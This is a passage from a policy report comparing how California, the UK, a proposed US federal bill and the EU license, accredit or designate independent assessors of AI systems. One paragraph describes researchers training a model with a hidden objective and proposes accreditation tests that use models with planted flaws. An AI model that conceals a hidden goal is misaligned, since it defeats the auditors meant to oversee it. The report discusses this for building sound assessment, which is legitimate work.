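| Accreditation | An accreditation body | Competence, impartiality, sound methods and good records | Usually yes | ANAB's accreditation of Schellman |
| Licence | Government | That it meets the conditions of the licence | No | The IVOs that the federal FRONTIER Act would create |

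Governments can combine these routes, for instance by designating only assessors that already have accreditation.

A compulsory scheme is not necessarily demanding. California has required every assessor to register without testing any of them. It has also set a difficult test and let assessors who haven't taken it keep working.

### California's registry and designation scheme

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The state Senate gave SB 813 final approval on 30 August by 37 votes to none, although some commentary that month reported that the bill had failed.

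*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to set up a registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. The definition would probably include an audit of whether a developer followed its safety framework, because SB 53 requires developers to follow it. It would probably exclude a test of a model's hacking skills done for the developer's own information.

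To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits contact details, a description of its services, a list of any accreditations it holds, and its standard procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It doesn't have to pass an exam or hold any accreditation, so a consultant who had never tested an AI system could appear on the same list as METR. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary knowledge and skills, but the agency has no duty to check this before the team starts work, though it may investigate when someone reports a violation.

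Once registered, auditors have more demanding duties. They may not audit their own work, such as a safeguard they helped the company build. They may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months in a role with real responsibility for the subject of the audit. The audit report must describe what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in its access. The auditor must keep supporting evidence for at least ten years. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem.

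Lawmakers weakened at least one rule before passing the law. An early version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they can start negotiating as soon as it ends.

The law has a separate route for licensed accountants. It treats those who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and reporting, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about these accountants. The profession's standards reflect decades of experience with conflicts of interest, but they were not written with language models in mind.

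SB 813 is more selective. It directs the same agency to designate some auditors as IVOs, because they have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. As the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and work out how it will handle applications, suspensions and terminations. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

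- assesses the risks of an AI system or model and identifies the metrics and methods behind its assessment
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it

An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but not from choosing a different IVO the following year.

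When the agency decides whether to suspend or terminate a designation, it must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, serious misstatements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Cybersecurity is included because an IVO may hold dangerous test results from several developers.

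SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO, and it gives developers that do only a weak legal advantage. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but doesn't settle the case. Connecticut offers a similarly weak advantage, and SB 813's may be just as unlikely to persuade developers to hire an assessor. Designation might matter more to assessors, who could use it to win business in Illinois or anywhere else that requires audits.

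According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards to recognise systems that went well beyond it. The final law has neither the commission nor the two tiers. Unless the agency sets a common standard, one IVO might accept a model whose safeguards attackers bypass in 1 of 100 attempts while another allows only 1 in 10,000, and both could be in good standing.

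Bogen, who helped to write *Going pro?*, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a "first step" towards a more complex system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI also called them a step in the right direction, though it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationwide. If Congress or California introduces such a requirement, the state will already have a list of assessors and a way to remove bad ones. Until then, there is no guarantee that any frontier developer will use them.

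### Why Britain wants to start with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but only a small share are independent assessors. Buyers have trouble judging the quality of these companies. Some offer certificates of competence in AI assurance, but none of the organisations that issued the certificates had UKAS accreditation.

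The roadmap compares three ways to improve quality. The government could support certification of individual auditors, support certification of the processes they use (such as a particular test for bias), or encourage accreditation of whole firms. It chose to start with individual auditors.

The government objected to certifying processes partly because of the cost and time involved. Certification under the Common Criteria, an established scheme for security products, takes six months to a year on average, and many companies have chosen not to seek it. By the time an AI test was certified, the models it was designed for might be out of date. Assessors also combine different processes for each client, and certifying a process might discourage them from improving it. The government also worried that people would take certificates as a sign that experts had agreed on best practice when they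 had not.

It considered accreditation of firms promising but premature, because assessors offer varied services and few standards exist to accredit them against. UKAS was already running a pilot to accredit firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, so the assessors closest to accreditation were those that check procedures.

Even a professional register would take time, because under the roadmap a consortium would first draft a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills auditors need, and map the information they require from clients. The roadmap also commits £11 million to new assurance methods, which may do more than planning to bring accreditation closer.

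Certifying individual auditors first makes sense when methods change every few months, since a well-trained auditor can learn a new test. But many of the worst temptations in auditing affect the firm, and a certified auditor usually doesn't decide which clients the firm accepts or whether it can afford to lose one. Britain would still need some check on firms before it could rely on their reports.

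### Certifying individual auditors

Most of the specialists Groves and colleagues interviewed favoured some kind of certification or accreditation. Certification could help clients avoid auditors with no relevant skills, give newcomers a clear way into the field, and let an official body punish malpractice by withdrawing an auditor's certificate. Several organisations, including BABL AI and ForHumanity, already train and certify AI auditors.

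The specialists agreed much less about what the certificate should cover. They named three important areas of knowledge (technology, law and policy, and risk management) but thought hardly anyone would be expert in all of them, so they preferred teams of different specialists. That makes it awkward to certify one person as an "AI auditor". Groves and colleagues therefore recommend separate tracks, so that one person might qualify to test language models and another to audit a bank's risk management.

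Interviewees did not agree on who should award certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted public or national body to judge quality, people with other priorities could capture the field.

Certification may be least useful for frontier models. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so a certificate could go out of date soon after someone earned it. Experienced evaluators also have little reason to apply, because developers already know them. If only newcomers took the exam, a certificate might become a sign of inexperience. Too much confidence in a certificate could be more dangerous. An auditor with a general certificate might feel qualified to approve a medical system and miss a risk that a doctor would have noticed.

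### Accrediting before the methods are settled

The main objection to all these schemes is that an accreditor needs something to check the assessor against, and AI evaluators have few settled methods. A water laboratory, by contrast, can use an established method for measuring lead. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noticed this gap when it reviewed OpenAI's proposed policy framework. OpenAI described in detail how federal law should override state law, but said far less about the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessor institutions on which the rest of its plan depended.

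A government that acts too early might make everyone use a bad method. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies a measure called the impact ratio. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. Several specialists interviewed for *Going pro?* thought this measure was inadequate, and one pointed out that it ignores accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless but would tend to score close to a perfect 1.0. Others thought the law was still worthwhile because it got companies used to being audited.

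California's SB 813 asks applicants to explain the metrics and methods they propose to use instead of prescribing any, so an evaluator could replace a weak test without waiting for the legislature. The agency judges these proposals along with each applicant's expertise and independence. It must also revise its criteria as technology and best practice change, with advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

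Evaluators seem to agree on much besides methods. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. It goes further than SB 813 by excluding evaluators that have other significant business with frontier developers. An accreditor could check all of these conditions today. The signatories also want developers to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree, which would show readers how unsettled the methods are.

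This reply is partly convincing, but such criteria have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001. An assessor could be independent, keep perfect records, explain its method clearly and still miss the danger. An accreditor can find out whether an assessor gets the right answer only by testing it on cases where the accreditor already knows the answer.

It could make them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. An accreditor could turn this kind of exercise into an entrance test. Suppose it prepared five models, each with a different hidden flaw, and accredited assessors that found at least four. An assessor that finds 90% of such flaws would pass with probability

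0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 92%

while one that finds only half of them would pass with probability

0.5⁵ + 5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 19%

With ten models and a pass mark of eight, the weaker assessor's chance of passing would fall to about 5%, while the stronger one's would stay at about 93%. The test would be expensive, since a team might need days to examine each model and the accreditor would need new flaws each time. It would also only show that an assessor could find flaws that people know how to plant, and flaws that arise by accident in a much more capable model might be harder to find. Still, the test would be better evidence of competence than a list of qualifications, and neither of California's laws prevents the agency from asking for it.

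An assessor that qualifies could still focus on the wrong risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. SB 813 allows this because it doesn't list the risks an IVO must cover. AB 1405 offers only partial protection. Its audit reports must disclose anything within the agreed scope that the auditor failed to assess, but they don't have to mention biological weapons, for example, if the developer and the auditor agree to leave them out of the scope.

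## How a licensed assessment would run under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire an assessor, whereas California will designate assessors without requiring any developer to hire one. The bill sets out the process from an assessor's licence application to the loss of the licence, with a deadline for nearly every step.

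Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It replaced part of their *Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages released in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows no progress beyond referral to two House committees. The sponsors are still revising the bill, so its details could change. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a summary of a new version on 19 November, but not the full text. The July text is therefore the only complete version. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

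### Who owes what

The bill divides developers into three tiers. It measures revenue and spending over the previous three years and includes affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
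| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

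Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, so a very large developer would need both a compliance auditor and an IVO. The compliance auditor must be competent but doesn't need a licence. The IVO would do what ARI calls adequacy assurance. The FRONTIER Act would delegate that job to a private body from the start, which ARI would never do.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out a loophole. A developer is in the top tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company that had not yet sold anything could spend well over $10 billion and avoid that tier. It would avoid the middle tier too, and would not need a safety framework or an audit. If it used its models only internally, it wouldn't have to publish reports on them either, because those are due when a developer deploys a model.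 King would put a developer in the top tier if it passed either test.

### Getting a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs, and would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules for doing so. Each applicant would submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks and methods it would use
- how it would prescribe fixes and check that the developer made them
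- how it would keep its methods up to date
- the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors

An IVO without a virologist could hire a specialist firm to test for biological risks, but it would remain fully responsible for the result.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the bill's safety standard. The second finding may be hard to make honestly. METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk at Anthropic. An applicant that admitted similar doubts might look weaker than one that didn't. It might help that panels of experts on particular risks could advise the Under Secretary.

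The bill leaves the meaning of "independent" mostly to the rules. For example, it forbids a developer from making a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, but it has no such clause for IVOs, which developers would also choose.

Very large developers would have up to a year to retain an IVO, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first licence followed at the end of March 2028, developers would need an IVO by the end of March 2029, and the first report might not arrive until September 2029.

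### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In symbols, a model with anticipated benefits *B* passes if

*B* > *p* × *L*

where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *L* is the loss it would cause. A real assessment would add up many possible catastrophes. The bill doesn't require anyone to express these quantities in dollars, but an IVO would need some common scale to compare them.

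Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits, and the main danger is that it helps someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If we value each life at $10 million, the loss is $100 trillion, and the model passes if the probability of such a pandemic is below 1 in 2,000. An IVO would pass the model if it put the probability at 1 in 10,000 and fail it at 1 in 1,000, but no existing test can distinguish between these two probabilities. The benefits are also uncertain, and much of the information about them would come from the company selling the model.

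Even with perfect measurements, the standard would have odd results. It allows more danger from a more useful model. If the benefits were $500 billion, the model could pass with almost a 1 in 200 chance of killing 10 million people. Passing also doesn't depend on whether the developer could cheaply make the model safer. For example, if the model with $50 billion of benefits had an expected loss of $10 billion, it would pass without a $1 million safeguard that would halve that loss.

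The definition doesn't specify what to compare the benefits with. If a rival already sells an equally good model, a new one may add little, but an IVO could count either all the benefits of using the new model or only those it adds. The definition also seems to include benefits of every kind, but it weighs them only against catastrophic risk. Widespread fraud wouldn't count against a model unless a single incident were large enough to qualify as a catastrophe.

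In practice, IVOs would probably avoid the calculation. They might check whether expert attackers can defeat the safeguards and whether anyone acts on the monitoring alerts, then state the conclusion the law requires. That could still be useful, because an IVO could report that a developer's promises were too weak, while an Illinois auditor can only report whether the developer kept them. King considers it a strength that the bill leaves technical standards out of the statute, because today's standards would soon be out of date. But leaving them out also means that two licensed IVOs could follow the law, look at the same evidence, and disagree about whether a model is acceptable.

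### One cycle of assessment

The IVO's work would be continuous. The developer must give it timely access, on request, to staff, systems, records and unredacted documents, including those about models that only the developer's employees use. The developer may impose only narrow security rules to protect its secrets, and the IVO must describe in its report any important limits on what it could see. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events. The July text requires developers and IVOs to keep reports and supporting material for at least five years, but an IVO that wanted to know why a manager approved a release could find that nobody had written down the reason.

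Each IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. Suppose it finds that skilled attackers need only two hours to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and it recommends a new classifier to screen requests. If it sends its report on 1 March, the deadlines are as follows:

- **1 March:** the Under Secretary and the developer receive the report at the same time.
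- **15 March:** the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
- **22 March:** the IVO must give the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- **31 March:** the developer must send the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the key findings. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

The government receives the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't veto it the way Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. But the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first.

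The developer may redact the public copy to protect trade secrets, security, safety or privacy, and must explain the redactions. If the federal attorney general or a participating state's attorney general thinks a redaction removes too much, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the original. Journalists and researchers can't request a review. The Under Secretary is outside the company and has the power to judge its redactions, which Anthropic's embedded evaluators lack.

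The public also might not see the IVO's opinion of 22 March, because the bill requires only the original report to be published. Readers might learn that the safeguards were weak and that the developer had promised to fix them, but not that the IVO thought the promised fix inadequate.

Now suppose the developer replies on 15 March, meeting its deadline, that it considers the new classifier unnecessary. The July text of the bill sets no fine for rejecting an IVO's recommendation. The Under Secretary could write rules on when correction is compulsory, and the Attorney General could sue if the developer had also broken its own framework. Otherwise the developer could leave the model on sale. The bill does set fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, missing a report or misleading the government. A developer that refused access for a year could owe $365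 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million under New York's pending bill.

### Out-of-cycle reports and emergency orders

Between regular reports, an IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, that its recommended fixes were no longer enough, or that something the developer had told the government was no longer true. A new model with unexpected hacking skills might lead to such a report. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or to check whether another assessor could reproduce a finding.

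If the IVO decided that a model fell short of the standard in a way that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use:

1. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts no more than 45 days.
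2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.

Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

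Under these rules, a developer that disagreed with its assessor could still release its model unless the Secretary intervened. This is closer to Ball's scheme than to ARI's, in which the developer has to wait. But the Secretary's emergency power is stronger than the one ARI proposes. ARI's emergency halt would lapse after 72 hours unless a court extended it. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A mistaken order could therefore keep a harmless model off the market for weeks.

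How many failures an IVO refers to the Secretary could depend on how it reads the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, any such chance that exists today is "present", even if the disaster is years away. An IVO that takes the literal reading might refer every serious failure, while one that reads "imminent" in the ordinary sense might refer almost none.

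The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. According to ARI, the administration already blocks releases without specifying its criteria. Under the bill it would have to give written reasons, although it might avoid the bill's limits by citing a different kind of danger.

### Revocation and immunity

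The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO seriously failed to follow it, if a change compromised the IVO's independence, or if the IVO breached its other duties. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete, or if a model it had verified failed to meet the safety standard.

Under the last ground, the IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and the model failed only because the developer didn't make that fix. This exception protects an honest assessor whose client ignores its advice, but it also rewards an IVO for reporting every weakness it can think of. A developer that received 80 recommendations might overlook the two that mattered, and the IVO could still cite those two to keep its licence.

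Victims of a catastrophe would have almost no chance of winning a lawsuit against the IVO, though the bill gives developers no comparable protection. If the IVO held a licence when it assessed the model, nobody could sue it for property damage. People who suffered serious injury, and the families of those who died, could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that acted consistently with its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of the term from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

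The threat of losing its licence may be too weak by itself to make an IVO rigorous, though King argues that it gives a stark incentive. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost an IVO $2 million and lower its chance of missing a serious flaw from 2% to 1%. If missing the flaw would cost it a licence worth $100 million in future profit, the extra month would save it an expected $1 million, so it would do better to skip the testing. If victims could also recover $400 million from the IVO, the extra month would save it an expected $5 million, well above the cost of the testing. These figures are invented, but any real IVO would lose far less from a catastrophe than the public would.

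The argument for immunity is that IVOs might not exist without it. The bill defines a catastrophe as causing more than $1 billion of damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. A single lawsuit over one could bankrupt a small research organisation, and insurers might refuse to cover it. A cap on damages could keep an IVO liable without bankrupting it, but the July text doesn't include one.

The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence. If there were only three IVOs and one served two of the largest developers, revoking its licence would leave both developers needing a new assessor at once. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. These reports would at least show the Under Secretary whether the other IVOs could take over the work of one that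 lost its licence.

### A threshold that can only rise

All three tiers depend on the threshold of 10^26 operations. The printed July text has "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the intended figure. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

King worries that better algorithms could let a leading developer reach the same capabilities with less computing power than before, or with less than its rivals need. Its most capable models might then be too small for the bill to cover.

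The company would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained, or started training, even one model above the threshold. But most of the bill's duties apply only to frontier models, so the company could release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing a report on it. If that model turned out to be dangerous, the company would not have to report the incident under the bill, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it.

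Progress in algorithms could widen this gap quickly. If developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. It would fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous.

The Under Secretary could not correct this, because the bill allows the thresholds to move only upwards, even though progress in algorithms is a reason to lower them. The bill requires a review of the thresholds at least every two years, and the Under Secretary must set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of progress in algorithms.

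The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies that a future regulator couldn't extend the law to them. But the revenue and spending tests already protect small companies from the most expensive duties, so lowering the computing threshold would mainly add model and incident reports. King wants the Under Secretary to be able to raise or lower the threshold. He would also prefer to cover any model that scores high enough on certain benchmarks, much as Hassabis proposed for his standards body. Benchmarks would track capability more closely than computing power does, but a developer could train a model to do badly on them.

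### Arguments over the bill

The bill has support from critics of its predecessor, the Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would have overridden so many state laws. King reports that Bullock has since described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

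Fathom, the nonprofit behind the state IVO bills, also welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which takes no money from AI companies, but the Act adopts the model Fathom has spent years promoting. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top executive had endorsed the plan. OpenAI's support may be more persuasive because it would be among the companies assessed, but a single federal assessment would also suit it better than a different audit in each state.

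King mainly argues that the bill would attract talented people, such as former AI company engineers and insurance specialists, to start IVOs that compete on their records. He expects developers to avoid an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a thorough assessor may also be slow, and developers might avoid it for that reason.

#### An office without a budget

Almost everything in the bill depends on the Under Secretary, who would write three sets of rules within 180 days, license the IVOs, review incident reports and rule on redactions. The July text creates this position in a single line of its definitions. It authorises no money for the office and gives it no power to hire technical experts at higher pay. The fees the office can collect cover only the cost of registering large developers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote,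 although the department's other under secretaries need one.

The earlier draft gave much of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing centre for testing AI, and authorised $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. King thinks CAISI can supply testing methods without becoming a regulator, and wants Congress to fund it separately. But the new office would still need its own staff to judge whether an applicant's methods work. With too few, it could license IVOs without examining them properly, or take so long to license them that developers owed no assessment for years.

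The bill also dropped the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new rules. The bill's confidential channel is open to the public only for reports of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, so it wouldn't cover a report that a developer hid test results from its IVO. The bill wouldn't stop a developer from firing an employee who reported an incident, either. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends restoring the earlier language.

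#### Preemption of state law

The fiercest dispute is about *preemption*, the power of federal law to override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. King notes that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The narrower July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws to AI companies.

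The meaning of "new" is unclear here. King takes the clause to cover new state laws, but the sponsors' summary describes it as aimed at existing statutes and names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The sponsors' reading would create a serious timing problem. The clause would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework and perhaps two before an IVO reported on them. If the bill passed in July 2027, Illinois would lose its audits before the first one came due.

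Supporters of preemption reply that companies shouldn't have to follow dozens of conflicting rulebooks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Most of it is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging a clause about catastrophic risk.

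Trahan's November summary would turn the clause into a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. Illinois could then keep its audits if they were more protective than the federal ones, and a state could cover models below 10^26 operations. But a large developer might have to satisfy a federal IVO, a federal compliance auditor and several state auditors. Some companies that supported the July bill because they hoped for a single set of rules may lose interest.

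## How the European Union delegates assessment

While Congress considers the FRONTIER Act, the European Union already has a law in force that gives private assessors a role. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers hiring software and medical scanners as well as frontier models. For AI systems sold for risky uses, the Act extends the EU's long-standing arrangement for toys and lifts, in which private bodies write the technical standards and sometimes check the products. Developers of the most capable models, by contrast, answer directly to a public office, and outside evaluators are involved mainly through a voluntary code.

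### How a private standard gains legal force

The Act calls an AI system *high-risk* if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to interview for a job, or if it helps keep a regulated product safe. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must manage its risks, use suitable data, let people oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. The Act states these duties in general terms. For example, it requires the risk that remains after safety measures to be "acceptable" but sets no numerical limit.

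*Harmonised standards* are meant to supply the detail. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes how they come about:

1. The Commission, the EU's executive, asks a recognised European standards organisation for a standard. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies.
2. A committee of experts, called JTC 21, drafts the standard. Commission officials attend as observers but don't vote or write the text.
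3. The Commission checks whether the finished standard meets its request and the law.
4. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, a provider that follows the standard enjoys a *presumption of conformity*. Suppose a standard called for providers of hiring software to test it on 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 from men, and to investigate any large gap. If a provider did this, an authority that still thought the software broke the rule would have to show why. A provider that ignored the standard could still sell its software, but would have to prove compliance another way.

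This presumption is a stronger incentive than Connecticut offers, where a verification is only evidence. But it concerns compliance with the Act, so it doesn't protect the provider from an injured customer's lawsuit.

### Which systems need a notified body

A provider can check most high-risk systems itself. The text that the European Union (2024) adopted reserves outside checks for a few cases:

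| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body of its choice |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions | As above, except that a public authority acts as the notified body |
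| AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | A notified body, where the law on that product requires one |

For biometric systems, standards therefore reduce outside checking as well as guiding it. If the rules applied today, a company selling face recognition would need a notified body, because no harmonised standard yet covers the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Once suitable standards exist, the company could follow them and assess its own system. A weak standard would then require too little of the company and also remove the outside assessor who might have noticed the weakness.

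When a notified body assesses a biometric system, it reviews the provider's quality management and technical documents. It can also examine the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. The certificate lasts up to four years, during which the body audits the provider periodically, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Four years would be far too long for a frontier model, but may suit a face recognition gate that rarely changes.

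### How a notified body gains and loses its status

Each member state must name a *notifying authority*, which examines applicants, designates the successful ones and monitors them. A state may leave the examination and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which has the same place in the chain of accreditation as it does for other kinds of assessor.

An applicant must name the types of AI system it wants to assess and show that it has enough permanent staff who understand those systems, their data and the Act's requirements. It can hire specialists, but must know enough to judge their work. It also needs secure systems, insurance and procedures to protect secrets.

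A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not design, market or use the systems it assesses, or sell advice that would compromise its judgement. However, the provider usually chooses and pays the body, as under most of the American proposals.

When a state designates a body, it notifies the Commission and the other states, which have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it isn't. If nobody objects, the body can start work, and its certificates are valid throughout the EU. A provider in Spain could therefore use a body in Poland, so one lenient authority could weaken the whole system. To discourage providers from shopping around, the Act requires them to declare that they haven't made the same application to another body, and notified bodies must tell each other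 when they refuse or withdraw a certificate.

If a body seems to be failing, its national authority must investigate, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its status. The Commission can also investigate, and can remove the body if the state won't act. The authority must also work out which of the body's certificates are unsafe and have the body cancel them. Other customers' certificates may stay valid for nine months if a national authority sees no risk in the systems and another notified body takes responsibility for them. These powers help only if somebody notices the failure, and a maker of defective breast implants kept its certificate for years before anyone did.

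### Late standards and missing authorities

Most of this system is not yet in use. The Act's rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law postponing that date, came into force on 27 July. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

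The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late standards. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, before the Act had passed. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025.

Only one standard, EN 18286, has gained legal effect so far. It covers a provider's quality management system, or how the company organises its work, and gained that effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Standards for most of the requirements for the AI system itself are still in development.

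The Omnibus also blames governments for setting up their conformity assessment systems late. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, only nine of the 27 had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, by 17 June 2026. A country can't designate notified bodies without a notifying authority.

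Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, also warned that a shortage of bodies able to review AI devices could delay the Act. An assessor experienced with heart valves won't necessarily know how to test a model that reads scans. Team-NB's members would gain from quicker designation, but the Commission found the same delays in its own consultations.

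*Article 35*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, requires the Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies and the work each may do, so anyone dealing with one can check its credentials.

### Does industry write its own rules?

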